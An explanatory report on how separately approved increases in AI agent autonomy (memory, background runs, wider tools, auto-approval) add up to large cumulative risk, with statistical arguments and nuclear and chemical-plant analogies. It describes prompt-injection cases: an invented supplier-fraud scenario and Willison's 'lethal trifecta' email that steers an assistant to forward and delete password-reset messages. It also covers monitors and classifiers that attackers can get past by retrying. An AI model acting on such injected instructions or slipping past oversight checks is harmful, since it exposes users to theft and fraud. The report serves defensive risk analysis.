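# Cumulative risk from small, separately approved increases in AI autonomy

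## How AI systems gain autonomy one release at a time, and how releases are reviewed

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. Companies that sell agents update them often. One update may let an agent remember earlier conversations, and another may let it work while its user is away or act without asking first. Each change usually passes some form of review before release, but reviewers tend to compare the product with the version just before it. As a result, the cumulative risk, meaning the risk of all these changes taken together, can be much larger than anything a reviewer considered.

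An AI system's autonomy is how much it can do, for how long and with what reach, without a person deciding each step. An increment is one release or setting change that raises autonomy and that someone approves separately.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. It can write that an email should go to the whole department, but it cannot send the email by itself. To turn the model into an agent, developers surround it with software called scaffolding, or sometimes a harness. The scaffolding gives the model a task and a list of tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "save a file". The model returns text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. The scaffolding then runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats the process until the task is complete or something stops the loop. *From Prompt-Response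 to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes the model as a kernel inside a control loop and no longer the whole application.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* notes that some people reserve the word "agent" for systems that run independently over long periods, while others include software that follows a fairly fixed script. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a definition that is useful for tracking changes. At time t, an agent consists of the model's parameters, θ_t, and a scaffold, Σ_t. The scaffold consists of the instructions, memory, tools and other control logic for matters such as scheduling and safety constraints. Behaviour depends on both θ_t and Σ_t, so a developer can change what an agent does, and how much of it happens without a person, while θ_t stays the same.

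*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without user involvement, and treats the level as a choice separate from capability. Its example holds nearly everything fixed: one model that can operate a computer screen, one set of tools, one computer, and one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At the lowest of five levels, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code. At the middle level, the agent plans and works over long stretches and consults the user for preferences. At the highest, the user only observes. The paper calls the range of tools agency and treats it separately from autonomy, so a program that can only use a calculator but runs unattended all day has low agency and high autonomy. Estimates of cumulative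 risk should consider both, since the damage an unattended agent can do depends on what it can reach.

There is some evidence that autonomy changes separately from the model in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it stops. At the 99.9th percentile, the duration nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each launch. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The figures cannot isolate a cause, because the users, their tasks and the product all changed over the same months, but they suggest that the model is only one of several things that determine how long an agent runs alone.

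According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs a task. An evaluator who looks only at these scores could easily miss a release that lets the agent act without the user's involvement but does not change its performance. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations decide separately how much autonomy to allow, with measured capability informing the decision but not determining it.

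### Four kinds of increment

Memory can make a misunderstanding or a malicious instruction outlast the conversation in which it arose, because the scaffolding saves notes and gives them to the model in later sessions. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that passing input can then have a lasting influence on behaviour. Text from a web page or a tool's output can become a stored rule, which can steer actions under permissions the user gave the agent before the rule existed.

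Background execution can lengthen the time an agent works unobserved. Someone might see what an agent does in an open window, but one that runs overnight or on a schedule may take many steps before anyone looks.

Wider tool permissions change which actions an agent can take. Zhang and Zhang distinguish competence (what an agent can infer or plan), affordance (which actions the scaffolding makes available) and authority (which effects the surrounding system permits). A release that adds an email-sending tool and permission to use it increases affordance and authority but can leave competence unchanged.

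Many agents show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. Auto-approval lets a rule or an automated check approve actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes one example. By default, the product asks before every file change and every command, so a user cannot start a large task and walk away, and some developers had responded by turning off all the checks. In auto mode, a classifier (an automated screening program) reviews each action, allows those it rates as safe and blocks the rest. Anthropic presents this as a middle path that carries less risk than skipping all permission checks, and acknowledges that some risky actions may still get through. Auto mode adds a safeguard for users who had disabled every check, but it takes a person out of most decisions for those who had kept the default.

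### An office assistant in five versions

In an invented example of how the four increments combine, a software company sells an assistant for office work. Version 1 can read the user's own mailbox and calendar and propose draft replies and appointments. It shows a permission prompt before saving anything, works only while its window is open, and forgets everything when the user closes the conversation.

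Version 2 adds memory because users complained about explaining their preferences every morning. The reviewers approve it because stored notes do nothing by themselves, users can read and delete them, and every action still brings up a prompt.

Version 3 adds background execution, so users can leave the assistant to sort the mailbox overnight. The assistant has the same tools and data as before, and anything that needs approval waits in a queue until the user returns. This also looks safe, and the reviewers approve it.

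In version 4 the assistant can send email from the user's address, edit files on the shared drive and submit payment requests to the accounts system. This is the largest step so far, and the security team spends some time reviewing it. The team accepts it because a person approves each action and the user could already do all of these things by hand.

Version 5 adds auto-approval. Users have been arriving at work to find forty prompts in the queue, and many approve them all without reading them. An automated check would at least examine all forty. Version 5 may well be no worse than version 4 as people actually use it, and the tools have already passed review, so the reviewers approve again.

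| | Version 1 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| How long effects last | Until the conversation closes | Indefinitely, in stored notes |
| How long nobody watches | The window must be open | Whole nights and weekends |
| What the assistant can reach | The user's own mailbox and calendar, for drafts and proposals | Also outgoing email, shared files and payment requests |
| Who decides | The user, action by action | An automated check, with the user as a fallback |

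Suppose a fraudster writes to the user, posing as a regular supplier with new bank details. With version 1, the worst result is a mistaken draft on the user's screen. With version 5, the assistant may read the message at night and store the new details as a note. A week later, a scheduled job uses the note to fill in a payment request. The automated check treats this as an ordinary payment to a known supplier and approves it. This fraud needs all four increments. If the developer removed any one of them, the note would not be kept, the user would be there to see it, the assistant would be unable to request a payment, or a prompt would appear before the payment went through.

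None of the reviewers was careless, and the reason given at each step was true. But the approvals of versions 2, 3 and 4 all relied on the permission prompt, which version 5 replaced. The reviewers of version 5 would have noticed this only by reopening three decisions that everyone regarded as closed. The example does not show how often this happens, and a good automated check might catch this particular fraud.

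### What reviewers compare

Before an ordinary release, a product team typically checks that the feature works and that customers want it, and a security team asks how an outsider could abuse it and what data it exposes. For new models, large AI developers also publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model and what they found. Many also have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on when they test their most capable models for severe risks and how they respond to the results. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists assessments before and after deployment, outside testers who try to make a system misbehave, and tests of components individually and end to end. Developers therefore sometimes review more than the latest change.

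But these extra layers apply mostly to models, and the office assistant could have run on the same model throughout. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and give less systematic attention to affordances and the context of deployment. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for a further risk assessment of later versions if the model has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. A memory feature or an overnight schedule does not fit easily into either category.

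In a marginal review, reviewers assess what a change adds to the previous version. In a cumulative review, they assess how the whole current system differs from a fixed earlier version, called the reference version. All four reviews of the office assistant were marginal. A cumulative review of version 5, with version 1 as the reference, would have started from the table.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls measuring marginal risk a sensible approach in general and says it is usually easier than measuring absolute risk. The result depends on the baseline, and developers have compared new models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, competitors' models and their own previous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline keeps moving, absolute risk may rise without anyone detecting it. *Distinguishing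 Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge each open-weights release (one that anyone can download and modify) against the previous one. These works are mainly about what models can do, such as how far they help someone build a weapon. Applying the argument to memory or auto-approval is an inference, though the comparison has the same structure.

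An absolute limit on risk would make the choice of baseline less important. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. An aircraft that exceeds this limit after ten small changes still violates the rule. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, and a change in scaffolding may not change the measured capability.

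Comparing two versions of an agent need not be technically difficult. Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose *AgentRiskBOM*, a structured record of what an agent can access, remember, change and do without approval, and a program that finds the differences between two such records. They made 33 artificial changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, and the program identified the type of change every time. The changes were to declared fields that the program reads, so the result is little evidence that it would detect undeclared changes in real products. But once the records exist, a reviewer can compare version 5 with version 1 as easily as with version 4.

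### Three separate claims

The worry about cumulative autonomy rests on three claims, and any of them could fail without the others.

1. Small steps can sum to a large risk, by plain addition or because they combine into a path that no single step opens. If safeguards improve as fast as autonomy grows, the sum may stay small.
2. Present reviews miss the sum. Developers or regulators who regularly compare the whole system with an old reference version, or hold it to an absolute limit, would be evidence against this.
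3. Developers and users seldom withdraw autonomy once they have granted it. If they withdrew it readily, an excess of autonomy would be a temporary mistake, and the failure of reviews to count the total would matter much less.

### The case for iterative deployment

Small steps also have advantages. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made it a principle to release systems in stages and learn from each stage before the next, a practice called iterative deployment. OpenAI argues that if AI progresses continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual release also gives society time to adapt. If a developer instead held changes back and released them together, reviewers could hardly overlook such a large change, but the developer would have less experience of how people use the system and more trouble working out which change had caused a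 failure.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving limited internal access to a model that could work autonomously for very long periods, then pausing access after observing failures that its existing tests had not captured. The company built new tests from those failures, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, and restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the old failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity. This is the company's own account and covers only several weeks after access was restored. It shows small steps working as their defenders intend, including a withdrawal of autonomy, though the withdrawal was temporary and affected only users inside the company. OpenAI also found that each action in a sequence can look acceptable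 while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve, which is a reason for caution about single approvals.

What a developer learns from one step may not apply to the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes operators deliberately widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and recording approvals, corrections and outcomes for each class. It cautions that such a record applies only to the model version, instructions and scaffolding the operators were using when they collected it. Detecting rare but serious failures may take more observations than a deployment can plausibly supply, and operators can count an action as a success before its failure surfaces. For the office assistant, a year of good results with version 4, when every action went to a person for approval, is therefore rather weak evidence about version 5.

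The outcome of a review also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, read the company's statement of principles as leaning towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If that were the rule, a small increment would nearly always pass, because small changes rarely produce evidence that strong. Iterative deployment does not require such a rule. A developer could release in small steps and measure at each one how far the system has moved from version 1.

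## The arithmetic of small approved steps

Risk from small steps can compound when reviewers compare each release with the last one. Features can also multiply one another's effects, and a small increase in risk is much harder to detect than a large one. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real product.

### Comparing each release with the last

Suppose a company approves a release if it is at most 10% riskier than the version before it. Risk here means whatever the company measures, such as the share of tasks in which an agent does something harmful. If ten releases in a row each use the full allowance, all ten pass, but the first is 1.1 times as risky as the original, the second 1.21 times (1.1 × 1.1), and the tenth about 2.6 times (1.1^10). If the company had instead compared each release with the original version, using the same 10% limit, it would have approved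 the first and stopped the second.

In general, let r_0 be the original risk, r_k the risk after k releases, and m the increase that a review allows. With a moving reference, the reviews guarantee only that

r_k ≤ (1 + m) × r_(k−1) for each release, and therefore r_n ≤ (1 + m)^n × r_0.

If every release is compared with the same fixed reference, r_n ≤ (1 + m) × r_0, however many releases there are. If each release is compared with the previous one, a stricter margin helps less than one might expect. With m at 1%, a hundred releases can still raise the risk by a factor of 1.01^100, about 2.7, because the total increase depends roughly on the margin times the number of releases. A company that halves its margin and then ships twice as often therefore allows about the same increase in risk over the same period.

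The inequality gives only an upper bound on the risk. If five releases each raise the risk by 10% and five each lower it by 10%, the product ends up slightly safer, at about 0.95 times the original risk. A moving reference is dangerous only if the changes tend to raise the risk.

Medical researchers have studied this problem under the name bio-creep. In a non-inferiority trial, they test whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by more than a set margin. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug because it is easier to take, and that drug may become the comparator in the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates the danger with four successive treatments, each tested only against the one before it, that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

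It is less clear that bio-creep happens often. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated one trial against placebo followed by ten non-inferiority trials, and repeated the series 1,000 times for each set of assumptions. A new drug had to keep at least half of the comparator's effect. As long as each drug worked equally well from trial to trial, bio-creep was rare. In the case described in most detail, new drugs were on average somewhat weaker than the original, yet an ineffective drug won approval in only 0.6% of the series. The effect of the standard treatment moved up and down over the ten trials rather than falling steadily. These results are a serious objection to the assumption that a moving comparator must lead to decline.

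However, the result depended on where the new drugs came from. In most of the simulations, candidates came from a fixed population of drugs, so a weak standard did not make the next candidate weaker. In a setting where the share of patients who could benefit was falling, Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried making candidates slightly less effective, on average, than the current standard. Under one set of assumptions, this change raised the proportion of series in which an ineffective drug was approved from zero to 23%. Software seems closer to this second case, because developers build each version from the last and any added risk carries over unless someone removes it. But the comparison holds only if new versions tend to be riskier than the ones they replace. There is some reason to expect this with autonomy, because customers ask for agents that do more with less supervision, but safeguards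 also improve between releases.

The same simulations point to a risk in using a fixed reference. Series of trials that ended with an ineffective drug on the market had typically begun with a trial that overestimated the original drug's effect by more than usual. Similarly, if a developer measures version 1 badly, the error carries into every later comparison with it.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated how well the margins used in 174 real trials would screen out worse treatments. They assumed that 69% of the new treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the comparator. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse. That figure depends heavily on the 69%, which they chose as a moderate scenario and did not measure, and it applies to single trials, not series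 of them. It still suggests that a competently run review can let through more steps down than steps up. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends tying margins at least partly to the original comparison with placebo, which amounts to keeping a fixed reference.

### When features multiply each other's effects

Compounding needs many releases. A handful is enough if each one increases a different factor in the same product. The expected harm from an agent can be written as

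harmful attempts × chance of not being caught × reach × persistence.

Harmful attempts are actions that would do damage if they went through, whether they come from a mistake or an attacker's instructions. Reach is how many items (messages, appointments, files) one uncaught action affects, and persistence is how many days pass before someone fixes it. If version 1 of the office assistant makes 10 harmful attempts a year, 10% go uncaught, and each of these affects 5 items for 2 days, the expected harm is 10 × 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 10 item-days a year. Suppose each of the four later releases then doubles one factor.

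| Release | Factor that doubles | Expected harm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | | 10 | |
| Version 2, memory | Persistence, from 2 to 4 days | 20 | 10 |
| Version 3, background execution | Attempts, from 10 to 20 a year | 40 | 20 |
| Version 4, wider tools | Reach, from 5 to 10 items | 80 | 40 |
| Version 5, auto-approval | Chance of not being caught, from 10% to 20% | 160 | 80 |

Harm has risen 16-fold. A company that tested each feature separately on version 1 would have found that each adds 10 item-days, and might have concluded that all four together bring the total to 50. The true figure is more than three times that. Auto-approval accounts for half the final total because it was added last. If it had been added first, it would have added only 10 item-days. A reviewer may correctly remember that auto-approval looked harmless in an early prototype, but that result doesn't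 apply once the other features have been added.

For many other pairs of features, the risks simply add, because the new feature opens a separate route to harm and leaves the existing routes alone. For example, a translation tool that sometimes garbles a contract does not make payment fraud more likely. In its guidance on changes to nuclear power plants, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, treats fires, floods, earthquakes and other hazards as independent and adds their contributions to risk. Addition can still produce a large total, but reaching one takes many more steps, and assessing each feature separately gives the right answer.

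A change can also reduce the risk created by an earlier one. If the automated check in version 5 lets through half as many harmful actions as users who approved their prompts unread, the last factor is 0.5 instead of 2, and the total rises fourfold instead of 16-fold. The factors also have limits. The chance of not being caught cannot exceed 100%, so it can double only a few times, and reach cannot extend beyond the systems that the company has connected. The risk is therefore unlikely to keep multiplying over dozens of releases. Under the formula, the first few releases that remove supervision or widen access are the most concerning.

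### Combinations of features

In the formula, each feature only raises or lowers a quantity, but a combination of features sometimes makes possible something that none of them allows alone. Four features form 6 pairs, 4 groups of three and 1 group of four, for a total of 11 combinations. Testing each feature by itself covers none of them. In general, n features have 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more, so a fifth feature adds 15 and ten features have 1,013 in total.

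A team that tests each release on the complete current product does better than this. As the office assistant gained its four features one at a time, such a team would have tested the first two together, then the first three, then all four, which covers 3 of the 11 combinations. If every customer runs the product with everything switched on, the last of these tests is the one that matters. But customers and administrators often switch features on and off separately, and an agent with one safeguard disabled may be more dangerous than the full product.

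The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives the best-known example of a dangerous combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Each part looks ordinary. Access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools. Exposure to untrusted content may only mean reading a web page or an incoming email. An agent can communicate externally if it can load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click, since the address can carry stolen information.

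An attacker can steal data through an AI assistant that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out, because language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they are reading. Willison imagines an email that tells an assistant its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. Without access to the mailbox, the assistant has nothing to forward. If it never reads text from strangers, the attacker cannot instruct it, and if it cannot send anything out, the attacker never receives the messages. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on many commercial products.

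The office assistant had two of the three parts from the start, since a mailbox holds private data and delivers text from strangers. Version 4 added the third, the ability to send email. A reviewer could easily approve that because every email program can send email, but ordinary email programs don't follow instructions in the messages they display, as the assistant might. Until version 5, a permission prompt gave the user a chance to block harmful actions that this combination made possible.

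Willison worries mainly about users who assemble the combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI agents, encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. Each supplier can review its own tool carefully and never see the set that a given user has installed. Willison is also sceptical of products that claim to catch, say, 95% of such attacks. An attacker can try again, and if attempts are independent, 14 of them give a better than even chance that at least one gets past a 95% filter. Willison advises users to avoid having all three parts at once. No review of a single tool could apply that rule, because it concerns the whole system.

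Some review tools do look at features jointly. Dutta and Moharir, whose record format for agents can also compare versions, mark an agent for priority review when it has both a high level of autonomy and access to high-risk tools. Seven of their 13 open-source agents met both conditions, but their overall risk score, which draws on six inputs, put only one of the 13 in its "high" band. They do not claim that the seven are unsafe, and they note that the score's cut-offs need human calibration. Still, a reviewer who relied on the score alone would have passed over at least six of the seven.

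### Why small increases are hard to detect

So far the reviewers have known the risk of each version exactly. In practice they have to estimate it from tests. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks and a new release raises this to 1.1%. A team runs each version n times and compares the two failure rates, p_1 and p_2. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided test at the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the increase if it is real (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of runs of each version is

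n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_2 − p_1)².

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution points for the 5% and the 80%, and the square of their sum is about 6.18. The term in square brackets measures how much the two results vary by chance. For the single release it is 0.0208, so the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0208 / 0.001², or about 130,000 runs of each version.

After ten such releases the failure rate is 1% × 1.1^10, or about 2.6%. To distinguish this from the original 1%, the team needs 6.18 × 0.0352 / 0.0159², or about 860 runs of each version. The gap between the rates is now 16 times as wide as after one release, and because the formula squares the gap, this alone cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 250. Results vary more by chance at the higher failure rate, so the overall reduction is a factor of about 150. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated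 Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a more conservative bound for agents that modify themselves, in which the required sample also grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected.

With a more realistic budget of 1,000 runs of each version, each of the ten marginal reviews has only an 8% to 10% chance of raising an alarm, and the chance that at least one does is 59%. But ten such tests would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time even if nothing had changed, so a team that sees only one alarm has little reason to believe it. A single comparison between the tenth release and the original, also with 1,000 runs of each, would have an 85% chance of detecting the increase.

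The cumulative test has drawbacks. The developer must keep the old version in working order, and the result does not identify the release that caused the increase. Enforcing a tight limit also takes many runs. The 10% limit against a fixed reference should stop the second release, but telling 1.21% from 1% takes about 31,000 runs of each version. A team that can run only 5,000 of each would probably notice the increase at about the fifth release. A fixed reference therefore catches the drift late, but still much earlier than a series of marginal tests, which may never catch it.

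If a release passes whenever the team finds no significant increase in the failure rate, a small test makes approval more likely. Under the rule used in non-inferiority trials, the developer must instead show that any increase is smaller than a set margin. If a release is exactly as safe as the last one, showing that the failure rate has not risen by a tenth takes about 120,000 runs of each version. Few teams could do this for every update. Showing that the current version is less than twice as risky as the original takes only about 1,200 runs of each, again if it is in fact no riskier. A coarse check of cumulative risk at regular intervals may therefore be the most that many developers can manage, and it gives protection that fine checks between successive versions do not.

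More runs do not help if the test is faulty. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when just 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting the new one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups become more alike. A test suite in which the agent hardly ever uses its new feature would make two versions look more alike in much the same way. The grader can also be wrong. In a simulation by Lonkar, harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the grader overrated each update by 0.25, so they looked like improvements. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten candidates, and raising the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference. When Lonkar's procedure measured the grader's error separately and corrected for it, no harmful update passed. The simulation used invented effects and involved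 no real agent.

Lonkar's proposed rule compares each new version with two reference versions. The new version must improve on the current one in at least one main objective, so that the update is worth having. To prevent gradual decline, it also must not fall more than a set tolerance below a fixed earlier version on any protected capability. A theorem in the same work extends this to chains of successive references.

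### Reviews that limit the total

The argument about moving references fails if reviewers also hold the whole system to an absolute limit, L. If they estimate the total risk of every new version and refuse any that exceeds L, then r_k ≤ L after every release, whichever earlier version they use for other comparisons. Risk can still rise towards the limit. With an original failure rate of 1% and a limit of 5%, reviewers would approve sixteen successive relative increases of 10% and reject the seventeenth. This rise is acceptable if the 5% limit was a considered judgement about how much risk to accept.

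US nuclear regulation works partly in this way. The NRC (1999) relaxed its rule on the changes that operators may make without prior approval, allowing no more than minimal increases in accident probability. It explained that operators of non-power reactors must judge a change against the facility as it exists, not as it was when first licensed, so the reference point moves as the facility changes. But operators must still meet the applicable regulatory limits. The NRC also saw that a plant's owner could defeat the rule by first revising the safety analysis and then finding that a later change satisfies the revised version. It therefore required changes to the methods of analysis to undergo the same evaluation as changes to equipment.

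Draft guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, makes the permitted step smaller as the limit gets closer (NEI, 2011). An increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident counts as minimal only if it uses at most 10% of the difference between the current value and the regulatory limit, and a separate guideline value also applies. The first step can use 10% of the original gap, the next 9%, the next 8.1%, and so on. After n steps, at least 0.9^n of the original gap remains, so the total never passes the limit. If the AI company in the first example had a limit of twice the original risk, ten maximal steps under this rule would raise its risk to 1.65 times the original, rather than 2.6 times.

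The NRC's guidance on larger changes limits both the size of each change and the plant's total risk, measured by the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core. An increase of more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year is normally not allowed. For an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator must show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, the NRC will consider the change without a calculation of the total, unless there are signs that the total is already well above that limit. This exemption leaves a gap, because a hundred changes of just under 1 in a million each would add up to nearly 1 in 10,000. To address this, the NRC asks operators to track the cumulative effect of past changes and to submit the effects of any that their risk model does not yet include. It acknowledges that synergistic effects are sometimes difficult to model.

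An AI developer could adopt the same structure, but capability thresholds would not be enough. The developer would need an estimate of total risk that accounts for changes in scaffolding. Nuclear operators have detailed models of how their plants can fail, and even these leave out some causes, such as how well the organisation performs.

The most convincing evidence that real AI reviews limit the total would be a record of reviewers rejecting a change that was small in itself, or demanding a new safeguard, because the system as a whole had reached its limit. It would also be strong evidence if the developer had set a written limit before the release on what the whole product may do or how often it may fail. So would published results for the same test on successive versions, with every feature that customers can activate turned on. A company's general statement that it tests its systems end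 to end is weaker evidence. It suggests that somebody looked at the whole system, but without a stated limit, reviewers cannot reject a release for exceeding it.

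## Accident investigations: creeping change in chemical plants and refineries

Chemical plants have reviewed their modifications one at a time for about fifty years. After an accident, investigators can often reconstruct who approved each change and what the approvers knew, so the industry's records are a good place to look for cases where reviewers missed the cumulative risk.

### Flixborough and the review of plant changes

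On 1 June 1974, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure through six reactors in a row. When the fifth reactor cracked, staff removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Systemic Investigation into Fuel Contamination* (2001), the engineers calculated that the pipe was wide enough for the flow and that a straight pipe would withstand the pressure. But each reactor stood lower than the one before it, so the pipe had two bends, with flexible bellows at each end. The pressure exerted a turning force on the bent pipe, which pushed the bellows sideways, a load they were not designed to bear. Some time later, the pressure rose slightly above normal and the pipe buckled.

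The court of inquiry concluded that a modification should meet the same standards of design and testing as the original plant. Companies developed a formal review for this purpose, called management of change. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made it compulsory for plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals. Paragraph 1910.119(l) of its rules requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities.

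1. Someone describes the proposed change and its technical basis, meaning why the plant needs it and why the design should work. At Flixborough, this would have called for a calculation on the pipe as built, with its bends and bellows.
2. Reviewers assess the effect on safety and health. For larger changes, a team may go through the process asking what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value.
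3. Staff identify the operating procedures that need to change.
4. The proposer states how long the change will last. A temporary pipe should have a removal date.
5. An authorised person approves or refuses the change.
6. Before start-up, the company trains the workers whose jobs the change affects, and updates its drawings, safety information and procedures.

A review like this would probably have exposed the weakness of the Flixborough pipe, provided that a reviewer understood pipe stresses. But all six steps concern one proposed change to the plant as it currently stands. The paragraph doesn't require reviewers to add up earlier changes, so a company can comply fully by reviewing each change separately.

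### Replacement in kind

The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Without some exemption of this sort, a plant would need a formal review for every new gasket. But a part can satisfy the specification and still differ in a way the specification doesn't cover. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) reports that manufacturers do not always tell customers about changes to their products until the customers order spares. A maintenance team could then fit a slightly different valve, believing it to be the same.

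The exemption also depends on someone noticing that there is a decision to make. Corrosion happens without anyone replacing a part, so it never prompts anyone to ask whether the exemption applies. A technician who raises the dose of a chemical within its usual range may not see this as a change either. AI developers face a similar judgement when they give a new model the same tools and permissions as the old one. If they treat this as a replacement in kind, the new model receives permissions that were approved for the old one, without review.

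### What creeping change means

Goff and colleagues worked at the Health and Safety Laboratory, which does research for Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). They define creeping change as small changes that often go unnoticed and can add up to a significant one, but happen so gradually that nobody carries out a hazard study. They report that the HSE's Key Programme 4, which examined ageing offshore oil and gas installations, found that the industry had insufficient systems for dealing with such changes. They do not say how many installations fell short, and their laboratory contributed significantly to the programme, so the finding is best read as the judgement of experienced inspectors and their advisers.

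Photographs from an earlier HSE programme show conditions that no engineer would have approved in a new design. On one installation, the structure under a refuge, a shelter meant to protect workers from fire or explosion for up to an hour, had corroded so badly that it stood on blocks. On another, a scaffolding pole stood directly in front of a nozzle that was supposed to spray water on a pressure vessel during a fire.

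These examples involve decay and neglect, so they are an imperfect model for software releases. But Goff and colleagues say that separately reviewed changes can also creep if they interact and the reviewers don't examine the interactions. They describe a related problem with the risk assessments that operators write to justify running while a safety barrier is out of service. Several may be open at once, and their combined effect is hard to assess. Some companies use them to manage a backlog of repairs, so temporary fixes become nearly permanent. This account comes largely from workshops with people in the industry. It shows that practitioners recognise the problem, but it includes no estimate of how often approved changes combine to cause an accident.

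### The Australian aviation fuel contamination of 1999

The ATSB mainly examined a case of this kind at Mobil's Altona refinery near Melbourne. The refinery made aviation gasoline, the fuel for piston-engined aircraft, in a process that used sulfuric acid. It neutralised most of the leftover acid with caustic, an alkaline solution, then injected an anti-corrosion chemical, Neutramine D, to protect equipment further along. The active ingredient in Neutramine D, ethylene diamine, reacts with copper and brass, which are common in aircraft fuel systems. Mobil expected any surplus to leave with the water it drew off later in the process.

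One pump circulated the caustic, and a second served as a spare. Both deteriorated in the second half of 1999, and staff made a series of adjustments to keep the unit running.

| Date | Change | Why it seemed acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Mobil adopts Neutramine D | It controlled corrosion better than the previous chemical |
| 20 September 1999 | One caustic pump goes for overhaul | The other pump can do the job |
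| 5 October | Staff halve the caustic flow to 150 cubic metres a day, below the alarm limit of 200 | The remaining pump keeps tripping its circuit breaker |
| 2 November | The remaining pump fails, and a smaller one from another part of the unit takes over | Production can continue, and the fuel still has to pass its tests |
| 5 to 15 November | The Neutramine D dose rises from 8 to at least 40 millilitres a minute | It protects the equipment, and similar doses have caused no known trouble |
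| 19 to 30 November | Three batches of fuel pass the specification tests | The fuel meets the specification |

The smaller pump was clearly not a replacement in kind, and Mobil's own rules called for a management-of-change review. The engineers discussed the effects among themselves but did not carry out the review. They correctly predicted that a weaker caustic wash would leave more acid and require more Neutramine D. They also assumed the usual tests would reveal any effect on the fuel, but none of those tests could detect ethylene diamine at the concentrations involved, and chemists later had to develop a new test.

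On 21 December, a Cessna lost power shortly after take-off from Moorabbin airport, and the pilot landed on grass beyond the runway. Mechanics found a sticky black substance in the carburettor, which turned out to be a compound of copper and ethylene diamine. On 10 January 2000 the Civil Aviation Safety Authority grounded every aircraft that might have used the fuel. The ATSB puts the number in the thousands, and the journalist Paul Phelan reported up to 5,000, over half the national fleet of such aircraft. By 3 February only about 1,000 were flying again, according to FlightGlobal. Nobody was hurt, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Mobil Australia copes with avgas crisis* reported that Mobil had offered A$15 million in compensation, while lawyers and aircraft operators put the losses closer to A$50 million a month.

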